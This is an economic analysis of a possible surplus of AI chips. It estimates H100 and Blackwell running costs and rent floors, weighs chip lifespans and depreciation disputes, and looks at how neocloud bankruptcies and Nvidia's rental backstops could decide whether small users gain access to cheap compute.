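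Many projects can't borrow at a reasonable rate. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told a conference in October that companies other than hyperscalers account for nearly half of the demand for new construction. These companies struggle to borrow unless a hyperscaler promises to buy the capacity, according to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. A SemiAnalysis article on GPU loans warns that if lenders keep insisting on such backstops, they will run out of projects to fund once the hyperscalers can promise no more.

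The crunch would lower rents if it reached the companies that rent compute. AI laboratories pay for compute partly with money from investors. If they could no longer raise it, they would give up chips just as the ones ordered a year earlier were arriving. Rents therefore depend largely on whether money runs out first for the companies that build data centers or for the companies that rent them. In November 2026 the builders had the most trouble, which may be one reason rents held up so well during the sell-off.

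### The case for continued scarcity

Patel expects chips to stay in short supply, possibly until 2028. The main shortages are in memory and in substrates, the layered boards on which manufacturers mount the chips. 李 reports that Japanese substrate makers have been cautious about expanding and that much of the new factory space for making chips will open only in 2028 or 2029. Power is easier to find, because a data center can install its own gas turbines or fuel cells. Shipments could grow as rapidly as JPMorgan forecasts and Patel could still be right about a shortage, if demand grows faster.

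SemiAnalysis also argued in the spring that rents had plenty of room to rise, because a business that gets five to ten times as much value from AI tools as it pays for them will accept much higher prices before using them less. This is reasonable as an account of what customers could afford, but it leaves out competition between sellers. Customers who can get nearly the same work from a cheaper model don't have to pay what the work is worth to them, and the fall in token prices since August suggests that many no longer do.

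Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI investment fund, went further in November 2026 and forecast far higher rents. His view and SemiAnalysis's both depend on AI soon doing much more valuable work than it does now. A laboratory whose models could replace expensive staff would outbid almost anyone for chips, including the small developers and universities that hope to benefit from a glut.

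Forecasts of chip rents have been wrong in both directions. In 2023 investors ordered chips as if H100 rents would stay high, and rents halved. Silicon Data publishes a forward curve, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand rents. The curve for late 2025 implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later, but the actual rent was $7.21. Because the curve launched only in April, the late-2025 figure may be a reconstruction. An error of that size in the other direction would take the B200 from about $7 to less than $4. That would hurt heavily indebted owners, but the rent would still be above the cost of building.

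## How cheap could stranded chips become, and for how long?

Once a company owns its chips, the purchase price is a sunk cost that it can't recover. If a chip costs 50 cents an hour to run, renting it out for $1 an hour may never repay the purchase price, but it earns the owner 50 cents an hour more than switching the chip off. As with surplus fiber, competition in a glut can therefore push rents down close to the running cost, which sets the floor.

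### The running cost of one H100

H100s usually come in eight-chip servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW). *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured a maximum draw of 8.4 kW per server during training. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) puts the draw under heavy load at 76% of the rating, or just under 1 kW per chip.

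Cooling and electrical losses add to the bill. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports that the data centers it covers used, on average, 1.36 times as much energy as their computers alone, with larger sites given more weight. American industrial customers paid 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Electricity for one H100 therefore costs about 13 cents an hour.

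Space costs more than electricity. A chip owner without a building pays a hosting company for the power it reserves, even if its servers don't use it all. The property company CBRE put the average asking price for a small block of power at $196.25 per kW a month in late 2025, and the price rose 4.3% in the first half of 2026.

| Cost per H100, per hour | |
|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling | $0.13 |
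| Hosting | $0.36 |
| **Bare chip** | **$0.49** |
| Engineers | $0.13 |
| Replacement parts | $0.03 |
| **Managed cluster, always rented** | **$0.65** |
| **Managed cluster, rented 70% of the time** | **$0.87** |

The line for engineers assumes that six people, each costing $200,000 a year, look after 1,024 chips. The line for parts assumes that 0.82% of chips need replacing each year at $30,000 apiece, roughly the cost of a chip and its share of the server in Philpot's *Neocloud Unit Economics*.

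Other estimates for a bare chip are a little lower. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses $0.40 per chip-hour. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) put the cost of hosting an eight-chip server in late 2023 at $1,871 a month, which is $0.32 per chip-hour. Hosting has become more expensive since then.

A managed cluster comes with a fast network between servers, shared storage and software that assigns jobs to chips. This equipment is mostly a sunk cost too, but someone has to keep it working. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that even a very good operator of 512 H100s can expect a failure about once a week, though restarting the server usually fixes it. Without two particular pieces of networking software, the chips exchange data at a fifth of their proper speed. A buyer who gets chips for almost nothing but doesn't know this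 will get much less computing power than it expects.

### How the floor could move

The price floor for stranded chips depends most on whether their owner also owns the data center or rents space in one. Running a one-gigawatt data center costs about $1 billion a year, as noted earlier, so an owner of both spends only about $0.15 per H100-hour. It could undercut every competitor that rents space.

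Hosting prices could also fall. After years of decline, they were about $120 per kW in 2021, according to WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more*. If a bust emptied enough data centers to return prices to that level, the running cost of a bare H100 would drop to about $0.34.

Some owners would rent out their chips for even less for a while, because they have already committed to paying the running costs. A neocloud with a long hosting lease owes rent on its space even if its servers are off. CBRE reports that more landlords now also charge for a minimum level of electricity use, between 60% and 85% of the power reserved. A busy H100 server uses about 76%, so under a contract with an 85% minimum, running it adds nothing to the electricity bill. The owner then gains from renting it out at almost any price until the lease ends or a bankruptcy court releases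 the owner from it.

Newer chips could push the price of computing below what an H100 costs to run. Nvidia's Blackwell racks each hold 72 chips and draw about 120 kW. At the same prices for hosting and electricity, each chip costs about $0.63 an hour to run. The B200 rents for 2.3 times as much as the H100, which is a rough measure of how much more work a Blackwell chip does. The owner of a stranded rack could therefore cover its running costs by selling the equivalent of an H100-hour for about $0.27. In a severe glut, owners would switch off many H100s because they would cost more to run than they earned.

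Nvidia's guarantees could keep prices higher. Under its backstop program, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at agreed prices if nobody else will, typically for six years. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) gives an example at the low end of the range, averaging $2.36 an hour for a GB300, which corresponds to about $1 for an H100. A neocloud with this guarantee has no reason to accept less from anyone else. But if nobody else paid the agreed price, Nvidia would be renting chips it doesn't need after its own sales had collapsed, and it could offer them to customers at whatever price they would pay.

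### How much training the chips would buy

At 40% of its top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 GPU-hours. That is about a twentieth of the compute that produced GPT-4. (At the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed, every run would cost a third more.)

| H100 rent per hour | 10^23 operations | 10^24 operations |
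|---|---|---|
| $3.08 (late November 2026) | $216,000 | $2.2 million |
| $1.00 (deep glut) | $70,000 | $700,000 |
| $0.40 (near the floor) | $28,000 | $280,000 |

Costs rise in proportion to the size of the run. They include only the final run, not the failed experiments before it or the salaries of the people who design it.

The larger run would take 1,024 H100s about four weeks, with perhaps eight failures. Patel and Nishball list 1,024 among the most common cluster sizes at neoclouds, so a developer would not need a giant data center. It would still need a working cluster, and $0.40 would not cover the cost of running a managed one. The lowest price therefore suits developers who bring their own engineers, or who find a seller that has to pay most of its costs whether or not it rents out its chips.

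Rents stayed well above these levels in the last slump. One-year H100 contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, which was still more than three times the running cost. A year earlier, Latent Space had calculated that anyone buying a new H100 would lose money if it rented for less than about $1.65. Rents therefore stopped falling at roughly the point where new purchases no longer made sense. For rents to fall to $1.00, supply would have to exceed demand by much more than it did after 2023.

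### How long the chips last

AI chips can work for much longer than most companies want to use them. Zeoli notes that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 after eight years. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure.

The operators of Delta, an American research supercomputer, replaced 0.36% of its A100s (the model before the H100) and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on about two replaced cards, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Even at 3% a year, though, 86% of the chips would still be working after five years. Zeoli prefers Delta's records to the often-repeated claim that 9% of H100s fail each year, which comes from Meta's account of training Llama 3. Faulty chips or memory interrupted that work 220 times in 54 days on 16,384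 H100s, but Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

The rent for an A100 chip has fallen from the $4.10 an hour that Amazon charged in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 now. The current rent is still well above the chip's running cost, and in August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

An owner can therefore recover the price of a chip long before the chip wears out. By Zeoli's calculation, an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 earned about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years, so a crash in 2027 would do its owner little harm. The stranded chips would mostly be ones bought near the end of the boom, with most of their working lives ahead of them. There would be many of these, because when the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old.

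### The dispute over six-year lives

Companies depreciate chips, which means they spread the cost over each chip's expected life. A longer assumed life means a smaller expense each year and higher reported profits. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) cites the investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry thinks chips last two to three years, while most owners assume four to six.

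The owners disagree about how long their servers will stay useful. According to *The Useful Life Question*, Amazon raised its estimate from five years to six in 2024, then shortened it for some servers in 2025, the same year that Meta lengthened its own. CoreWeave uses six years, and Nebius moved from four to five in January 2026 (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*).

Part of the disagreement is about how to define a chip's life. One critic of the six-year figure, quoted by Fortune (2026), counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its depreciation and the cost of the money invested in it. But its owner will keep it running as long as the rent covers the running costs alone. A glut consists of chips that earn enough to cover their running costs but not the other two, so Burry could be right about the investment and the chips would still be available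 to rent for years.

Resale prices in 2026 support the view that AI chips have long useful lives, but they are prices from a shortage. Silicon Data found that used B200s were selling for 158% of their original price in October, and that A100s and H100s were also holding their value better than expected, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang now says a GPU lasts at least eight years. At the height of an earlier shortage in mid-2024, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000, but prices then fell sharply, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Rajgopal points out that few used AI chips change hands, so the price at any one moment can be misleadingly high or low.

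A fall in rents would force some owners to record a loss. American accounting rules require a write-down when the cash equipment is expected to earn is less than its book value. An H100 that cost $40,000 and is halfway through a six-year life would have a book value of $20,000. Rented around the clock at $3.08 an hour and costing $0.49 an hour to run, it would earn about $68,000 in its remaining three years. At $1.00 an hour it would earn about $13,000, and the owner would have to write it down to what a buyer would pay. At $0.40 it would lose money and be worth little more than its parts.

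### What would end a glut

Failures would remove chips slowly, and software support would run out sooner. After eight years, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, the software that nearly all AI programs use to run on its chips. The H100 came out in 2022, so on the same schedule it would lose support in about 2030. Old software would still work, but new models might not run on it. Repairs could also become harder after a bankruptcy, since some faults require the manufacturer to replace a server under warranty. Owners could take parts from idle servers, but they would then have fewer servers to rent out.

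Owners could replace old chips with better ones while the old ones still work. A data center has a fixed supply of power, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that once new chips earn enough more per kilowatt, an owner makes more money by replacing the old ones, even if they still cover their costs. Feeley expects a surplus of chips while power stays scarce, which would make such replacement common. Owners would have less reason to replace old chips if the bust also emptied data centers, because the old chips could keep running without displacing new ones. Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every 18 to 24 months, according to Fortune (2025). If a collapse in sales led it to slow down, old chips would stay competitive for longer.

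Demand catching up after manufacturers cut production would probably have the largest effect. Manufacturers would cut back because few customers would pay full price for a new chip when nearly new ones were selling at a discount, though orders already in progress would keep arriving for perhaps a year. Suppose there were then twice as many chips as customers wanted, and manufacturers made only enough to replace the ones that wore out. If demand grew by 50% a year, it would absorb the surplus in about 20 months. The fiber glut was far larger. Capacity had grown about 30 times as much as traffic, so demand that doubled every year would have needed five more years to catch up, even if nobody had added capacity.

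Low prices would attract new uses, as they may have done before H100 rents recovered in early 2026. If demand for AI kept growing at all, rents near $0.40 would be unlikely to last more than two or three years. They could last longer if many businesses gave up on AI, but then fewer people would want the chips at any price.

### Why new racks are hard to resell

An eight-chip H100 server is self-contained and air-cooled. The chips communicate inside the box, and a buyer can put the server in an existing data center that has about 10 kW to spare. Running it costs about $34,000 a year at current prices, which a university department or a small company could afford.

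Each Blackwell rack is a single machine the size of a wardrobe. Its 72 chips communicate through switches and copper connections built into the rack, which also supplies their power and liquid cooling, so a buyer can't simply remove a few chips and plug them in elsewhere. A whole rack costs about $400,000 a year to run, and few buildings can house one. Racks of ordinary servers used to need only 3 to 10 kW, and CBRE reports that converting an air-cooled data center to liquid cooling can take more than six months.

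In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li of the hardware-recovery company Re-Teck argues owners have to plan for resale before they install the equipment. Her company would profit from such planning, but her argument is sound on engineering grounds. An owner that hasn't planned for resale will find it easiest to sell the racks in place, along with the building and its power connection. Small customers could still rent a few of the chips from the site's buyer.

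## Would the chips go to many small buyers or a few large ones?

Large companies would probably end up owning most of the chips from failed neoclouds, but small customers might still be able to rent them. A company with 50,000 chips can rent them to dozens of customers or rent them all to Microsoft, so the number of owners doesn't show how many customers use the chips. Neoclouds are the most important owners to track because their creditors may force them to sell.

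### How a neocloud fails

In Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow* (2026), data center lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler says that neoclouds sign 15-year leases on their buildings, while their customers commit to renting chips for anything from an hour to three years. He calls neoclouds "WeWork 2.0", after the office-sharing company that went bankrupt. Many of the biggest customers are hyperscalers that need extra chips only until their own data centers open. If they leave and nobody replaces them at a similar price, the neocloud still owes its rent and loan payments.

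This describes small neoclouds better than the largest ones, which sell much of their capacity on longer contracts. CoreWeave says a typical five-year contract can repay the debt on the chips it covers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026). Investors are less confident. CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June, and in October the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years, according to Osmonbekov's *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (2026). Sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on risk, so the true odds are probably lower.

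Once a neocloud misses payments, its secured lenders can claim the assets it pledged, which often include the chips. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan in March had Nvidia chips as collateral and an investment-grade rating, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*. Lenders were also relying on a contract Meta had signed for the capacity, and Nishball and colleagues calculate that CoreWeave paid only 0.9 percentage points more interest than Meta would have.

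In Feeley's example of how chips can fail as collateral, a company buys a $1 billion cluster with $700 million of debt, and in two years the chips lose 57% of their value, as much as H100 spot rents fell in the last slump. They are then worth $430 million, $270 million less than the original loan. But this leaves out what the company has repaid. On a five-year loan at 7% with equal installments, it would owe about $450 million after two years, so the lender would lose little. If the same fall came after one year, the company would still owe about $580 million. The risk to lenders is therefore greatest when chips are bought just before a crash or when loans let the borrower put off repayment.

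After a default, a secured lender can ask a court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the collateral. The borrower can respond by filing for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating and stops creditors from seizing its property while a court settles its debts. The law firm Duane Morris warns in *Bankruptcy Court Holds That Receivership Order Divests Debtor's Manager of Authority* (2026) that a filing can cause long delays and high costs for the lender, and that the court may even rewrite the loan. Delay is especially harmful when the collateral is chips, because a six-month court fight uses up a tenth of the remaining life of a chip with five useful years left.

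A bankrupt company also needs cash to keep operating, and whoever lends the money gains influence over the sale. NFN8, a Bitcoin miner that filed for Chapter 11 in February 2026 after a fire, borrowed $2.75 million from Twelve Bridge Capital to fund its operations, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11 After Fire Cuts Capacity*. NFN8 then worked out the sale timetable with its broker and Twelve Bridge, and told the court that a long case could permanently deplete the value of its assets, according to Chapter11Cases' *NFN8 Group Seeks Court Approval for Bidding Procedures*.

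### Selling the site, the contracts or the servers

The closest cases to a neocloud bankruptcy come from cryptocurrency mining, which also fills buildings with specialized chips wherever power is cheap. Poolin, a Bitcoin miner, filed for Chapter 11 in July 2026 with more than $173 million in liabilities, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*. Thor CALAP made an opening bid of $52 million for Poolin's Texas business, with $15 million for the Pyote site, including its power rights and equipment, and $37 million for the power rights and equipment at the Tarbush site. Other bidders could top that bid at auction, and Poolin could sell the two sets of assets separately if that brought in more, according to The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11, sets $52 million floor bid*.

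TheEnergyMag's *Poolin Files Chapter 11, Lines Up $52M Sale* (2026) reports that another company had agreed to buy the Texas business for $49 million in December 2023, but the deal never closed. The price of the sites therefore did not fall over two and a half years, while Poolin lost millions of dollars selling equipment, which suggests that bidders mainly wanted the power. The case is only a rough guide to AI chips, because Bitcoin machines do only one job, while GPUs have many possible users and should resell better.

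Whole sites don't always sell quickly. In May 2026, a bankrupt data center affiliated with Texas A&M University asked the bankruptcy court for permission to hire a banker to find alternatives to a long-planned sale, according to *Texas A&M Data Center Seeks New Buyer For Ch. 11 Sale* (Lever, 2026).

When a neocloud has one dominant customer, that customer may take over the neocloud's contracts instead. Nscale, a British neocloud, rents a former Bitcoin mine in Ward County, Texas, and plans to install about 104,000 GB300s there to serve Microsoft. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Nscale's lenders would then have little reason to move the chips, because Microsoft would control the building and already wants them. Microsoft might still have to negotiate, since American bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce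 clauses that take a contract away from a company because it is insolvent.

Ownership of the same site was spread among many creditors, but the building's full original capacity now goes to a single tenant that serves Microsoft. The landlord, Ionic Digital, came out of the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, whose creditors received shares in the new company. In the first quarter of 2026, Ionic earned $44.0 million from leasing and only $7.4 million from mining, according to TheEnergyMag's *Ionic Raises $400M as AI Revenue Tops Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

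Selling servers separately from their data centers is the outcome most likely to spread the chips among many buyers, but it is also the most wasteful. The building and its electrical systems, which would be left behind, make up 30% to 50% of a data center's cost, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Selling 50,000 chips in eight-chip servers would mean finding buyers for 6,250 machines and shipping each one to a place with enough power.

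Some neoclouds could be broken up anyway because they don't own their machines. NFN8 had obligations to more than 250 companies and investors that leased equipment to it. If a neocloud with that many lessors stopped paying, each could try to take back its share of the servers. Most would then have servers but no data center to run them in, so an offer from a single buyer to take everything in place would appeal to them too.

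### Why large buyers have the advantage

Large companies can pay more for the same chips because they borrow more cheaply. Suppose a cluster will earn $10 million a year for five years, after running costs. A buyer that borrows at 5%, about the yield on Meta's five-year bonds in July, could pay $43 million for it and break even, while one that borrows at 15% could pay only $34 million. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that CoreWeave was borrowing at 14% to 17%, and a startup without CoreWeave's contracts would probably pay a higher rate or get no loan.

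Some large companies have also already committed to backing smaller ones. Google has guaranteed the leases at all five American sites of the neocloud Fluidstack, according to Measured AI. If Fluidstack failed, Google would owe the rent and would be the obvious company to take over the space.

Feeley thinks most of the value in a default lies in sites with power. Chips are easy to replace, he argues, but the median American power project completed in 2025 took 61 months to go from applying for a grid connection to operating. He expects highly rated companies, hyperscalers and government-backed investors to buy the sites for a fraction of what they cost to build. That figure of 61 months is for power plants, though, and data centers can avoid much of the wait by installing their own gas turbines. Feeley wrote in late October that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his view but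 that he saw none, although rents had been rising for most of the year.

Other buyers may want the sites but not the work of running an AI business. Nandlall (2026) writes in *What will an AI crash look like?* that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply in a crash. They would need a cloud company to operate the chips, or a tenant that brings its own chips.

Elon Musk predicted in October that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death and consolidation" because lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend entirely on AI data centers. He said SpaceX could still borrow $40 billion for chips because it had a high credit rating and income from satellites and rocket launches (Wheatley, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up*). SpaceX competes with neoclouds to rent out chips, so Musk isn't a neutral observer.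 He also overstated how tight credit was, since Nebius got its loan from Citigroup that same month. CoreWeave told Osmonbekov that lenders distinguish between companies building speculative capacity and those with contracts and creditworthy customers.

The research firm Gartner similarly expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating by 2030. But these closures wouldn't necessarily release many chips. According to Measured AI, six companies earn the vast majority of neocloud revenue, so around 160 of Musk's 200 companies could close while most of the industry's chips stayed where they are. Whether CoreWeave survives probably matters more than what happens to the 100 smallest neoclouds combined.

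### What the railroads suggest

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in a Brookings Institution article that a railroad-style bust in AI could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026).

American railroads had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. During the largest boom, in the early 1870s, construction spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). The industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873 as J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganized bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to CITP Blog's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Morgan's role supports Wheeler's view because it shows how a financier with money in a bust can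 gain control of companies that others built.

The comparison with railroads is weaker in two respects. The only railroad between two towns could charge what it liked, whereas a customer who dislikes one cloud company's prices can rent similar chips in another state. Railroads also took about 30 years to consolidate, and chips from 2026 will be out of use well before 30 years have passed. A slow wave of mergers would therefore concentrate ownership of sites and power connections much more than ownership of the surplus chips.

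CITP Blog argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing this time, whether today's owners stay profitable or a bust leads to consolidation. It makes an exception for the research behind open-weight models, which could outlive a bust and support later innovation. Unlike a data center, a published model can't end up with a single owner.

### How small users could still gain

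A lender that has repossessed a cluster wants to sell it quickly, because it doesn't want to run the cluster and the chips lose value every month. The case for wide diffusion usually starts with this urgency. But an urgent sale favors buyers who already have cash and electric power available, so it can lower the price without widening the range of buyers.

The supply of old chips is a better reason to expect small buyers. A hyperscaler that is short of power may decline used H100s at almost any price, but a university with 10 kilowatts to spare has no better use for that power. Chips would therefore most likely reach small owners in eight-chip servers that large companies no longer want.

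For most small users, though, renting would matter more than buying. A single owner of 50,000 H200s could rent out 48 clusters of 1,024 chips at once, each large enough for the 10^24-operation training run described earlier. The renters wouldn't have to house the chips or deal with broken ones.

Small buyers might benefit from better contract terms even before rents fell. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year contracts, and some of these wanted up to the whole year's rent in advance. Startups were renting fewer chips than they needed, or committing for longer than they wanted. At late-November rents, a startup renting 512 H100s for a year would need $13.8 million to pay it all in advance, but about $1.15 million at a time to pay monthly. An owner with empty servers would have good reason to offer monthly payment and to accept customers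 it had previously ignored.

If a few large companies owned most of the chips, small users' access would depend on whether those companies wanted to rent them out. Cloud companies with idle chips would compete for small customers, but a company that bought a bankrupt neocloud to train its own models might not rent out any. Concentrated ownership would therefore harm small users least when the surplus is large and several owners have more chips than they can use.

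Governments could also become owners. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper published by Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud and fund AI research that companies may abandon. One public owner could serve thousands of researchers, but it would need an operating budget as well as cheap chips. At $1 billion a year per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt site with about 48,000 GB300s would cost around $100 million a year to run.

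### Nvidia's promise to rent unwanted chips

Nvidia's backstops could keep some neoclouds out of bankruptcy. Nvidia promises to rent any chips that other customers don't want, at guaranteed prices, for six years. In return, it takes a share of whatever the neocloud earns above those prices.

In the example worked out by Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud rents out GB300s on one-year contracts at $6.75 an hour. Nvidia's guaranteed price, the floor, is $3.68 in the first year, and its share of the excess is 40%. The excess is $3.07, so Nvidia gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52. The same terms give these results at lower rents:

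| Market rent per GPU-hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | $0 |
| $2.00 | $3.68 | –$1.68 |

The last row assumes that the neocloud uses the backstop and that Nvidia then rents the chips to someone else at the market price. The floor drops in later years, so the neocloud's income would also fall, but on a schedule its lenders know in advance. Banks want the income from the backstop alone to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, particularly in the first few years. A neocloud that relied on it would roughly break even or lose a little, but it could keep paying its debts, so it would not default and its chips would not go to a bankruptcy auction.

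Nvidia says it wants to give more kinds of customers access to compute. With Nvidia's guarantee, a neocloud can borrow without a hyperscaler's backing, even for capacity it plans to rent to startups for a few months at a time. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want a broader set of buyers, because hyperscalers design chips that compete with its own.

While rents stay high, the backstops should work as Nvidia intends, but in a bust they would concentrate control of the chips. Neoclouds would still own and run the chips, but Nvidia would rent them, perhaps from many neoclouds at once, and decide who used them. It could sublet them cheaply, which would suit small users. But every cheap rental would compete with the new chips Nvidia was trying to sell, so it might prefer to use the capacity for its own research or leave some of it idle. Since Nvidia would owe the rent either way, I suspect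 it would sublet most of the chips but avoid undercutting its own customers.

Nvidia already rents back chips it has sold. It has committed to buying $6.3 billion of services from CoreWeave through 2032, which absorbs unsold capacity, and it is paying Lambda, another neocloud, $1.3 billion over four years to use 10,000 GPUs, according to Measured AI. AMD has offered similar support to cloud companies that buy its chips, and would use the capacity to develop its own software. If chipmakers did this in a glut, they would take unused chips off the rental market, and those chips would not be rented out cheaply.

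The backstops announced by July 2026 were small compared with the whole market. Nvidia has given the neocloud SharonAI a guarantee worth $4.88 billion for up to 40,000 GB300s in Australia, or about $2.33 per chip per hour. If Nvidia had to rent all of them and could sublet them for only $1 an hour, it would lose around $470 million a year, which it could easily afford. A second deal covers a 360-megawatt site in Indonesia. Nishball and colleagues report that many more neoclouds have undisclosed backstops or are negotiating for them.

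A larger program announced in August would work differently. Nvidia and six investment firms plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centers, and Nvidia may choose to support up to $125 billion of it, according to SiliconANGLE. At $50 million per megawatt, $500 billion would pay for ten gigawatts, or almost five million GB300s. But the final agreements were unsigned in August. Nvidia's support would cover the chips' value after their first contract ends, so Nvidia could have to pay lenders for their losses without getting the use of the chips.

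### Who took spare capacity in 2026

Two large companies had more compute than they needed in 2026. According to Stonepeak's *The Adolescence of AI*, Meta announced that it would offer much of its AI infrastructure to outside customers because its own models weren't using it, and SpaceX leased its Colossus data center to Anthropic shortly before selling shares to the public. Stonepeak, an infrastructure investor, presents both events as signs of a maturing market.

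The chips did not change owners in either case. Both companies could afford to keep them and look for customers to rent them, even though Meta's free cash flow had fallen to minus $2.1 billion by October. This supports the view that large owners will rent out surplus chips before selling them. Meta's plan could widen access if the company accepts small customers, but an announcement is little evidence of who will use the chips.

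Meta had also been acquiring capacity. Its March contract with Nebius included $12 billion of dedicated capacity and a $15 billion option tied to capacity that Nebius hadn't sold, according to Measured AI. An arrangement like this lets a company claim a neocloud's spare chips before they reach the open market.

The Colossus lease is clearer evidence for consolidation. SpaceX, one of the world's largest chip owners, had spare capacity, and Anthropic, one of the largest AI laboratories, took it. A startup could hardly have rented a whole data center, and SpaceX had good reason to prefer one large tenant to hundreds of small ones just before its share sale. But chips were scarce at the time and laboratories were outbidding nearly everyone, whereas in a real glut Anthropic might also be trying to get rid of chips.

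Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on SpaceX's H200s is an early sign of where used chips might go. Their largest user has finished with them while they still have years of working life. If many smaller customers rent them in 2027, access will have spread without any chips being sold. If another large laboratory takes them all, that will suggest that even older chips go to the biggest users first when compute is scarce.

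## Which AI capabilities can cheap, scattered chips spread?

A customer who rents 1,000 surplus chips in one building can do more with them than with the same number spread across 125 servers around the country. The advantage is large for pretraining, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but very small for running a finished model for many separate users.

### Why pretraining needs fast links

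In each step of pretraining, the chips process different batches of text and calculate small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They then combine these calculations and apply the same changes to every copy of the model before starting the next step. The chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so one slow link can leave thousands of them idle.

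Meta's clusters of 24,576 H100s give each chip a network link of 400 gigabits a second, according to Lockwood's *Meta's H100 clusters*. A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second, less than a six-thousandth of that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over such connections with the standard method, because each of some 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

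A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so chips also exchange data within each step. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges its chips to handle this. Chips that share the arithmetic for a single layer need the fastest links, so Meta keeps them in the same part of a building. Groups of chips that handle successive layers can be somewhat further apart. Only the data for pooling updates travels between buildings, and it made up 11.3% of all traffic in a deployment of 100,000 GPUs.

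Many recent models are harder to split up. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, which are often on different chips. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *X-MoE* reports that on 64 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer, this communication between chips usually took more than half the training time for a model with many specialized experts, compared with about 10% for older designs. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports in *Mixture of Kittens* that communication had also become the limiting factor in its production training. It redesigned its software around the fast links inside Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

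Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 took, in 90 days. With H100s at 40% of their top speed, the run takes 7 million GPU-hours, or about 3,250 chips running around the clock. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time takes ten times as many chips. If slow links between the chips cut them to 20% of their top speed, the smaller run would need 6,500 chips, and renting them at half the usual price would save nothing.

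### Which work tolerates scattered chips

This table starts with the work least hampered by scattered hardware. The figures are rough and assume H100s, which have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory each.

| Workload | Chips | Memory per billion parameters | Links between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 1–8 per experiment | Up to 16 GB | None |
| Large-scale inference | 1–8 per copy of most models, with any number of copies | 1–2 GB | Ordinary internet |
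| Fine-tuning | One to a few dozen | 1–16 GB | None for small jobs, fast links for large ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Dozens to thousands | 1–2 GB to generate answers, 16 GB to update the model | Internet for generating answers, fast links for updating the model |
| Pretraining | Hundreds to 100,000 | About 16 GB | About 400 Gb/s per chip, or 0.1–5 Gb/s between sites that rarely merge their work |

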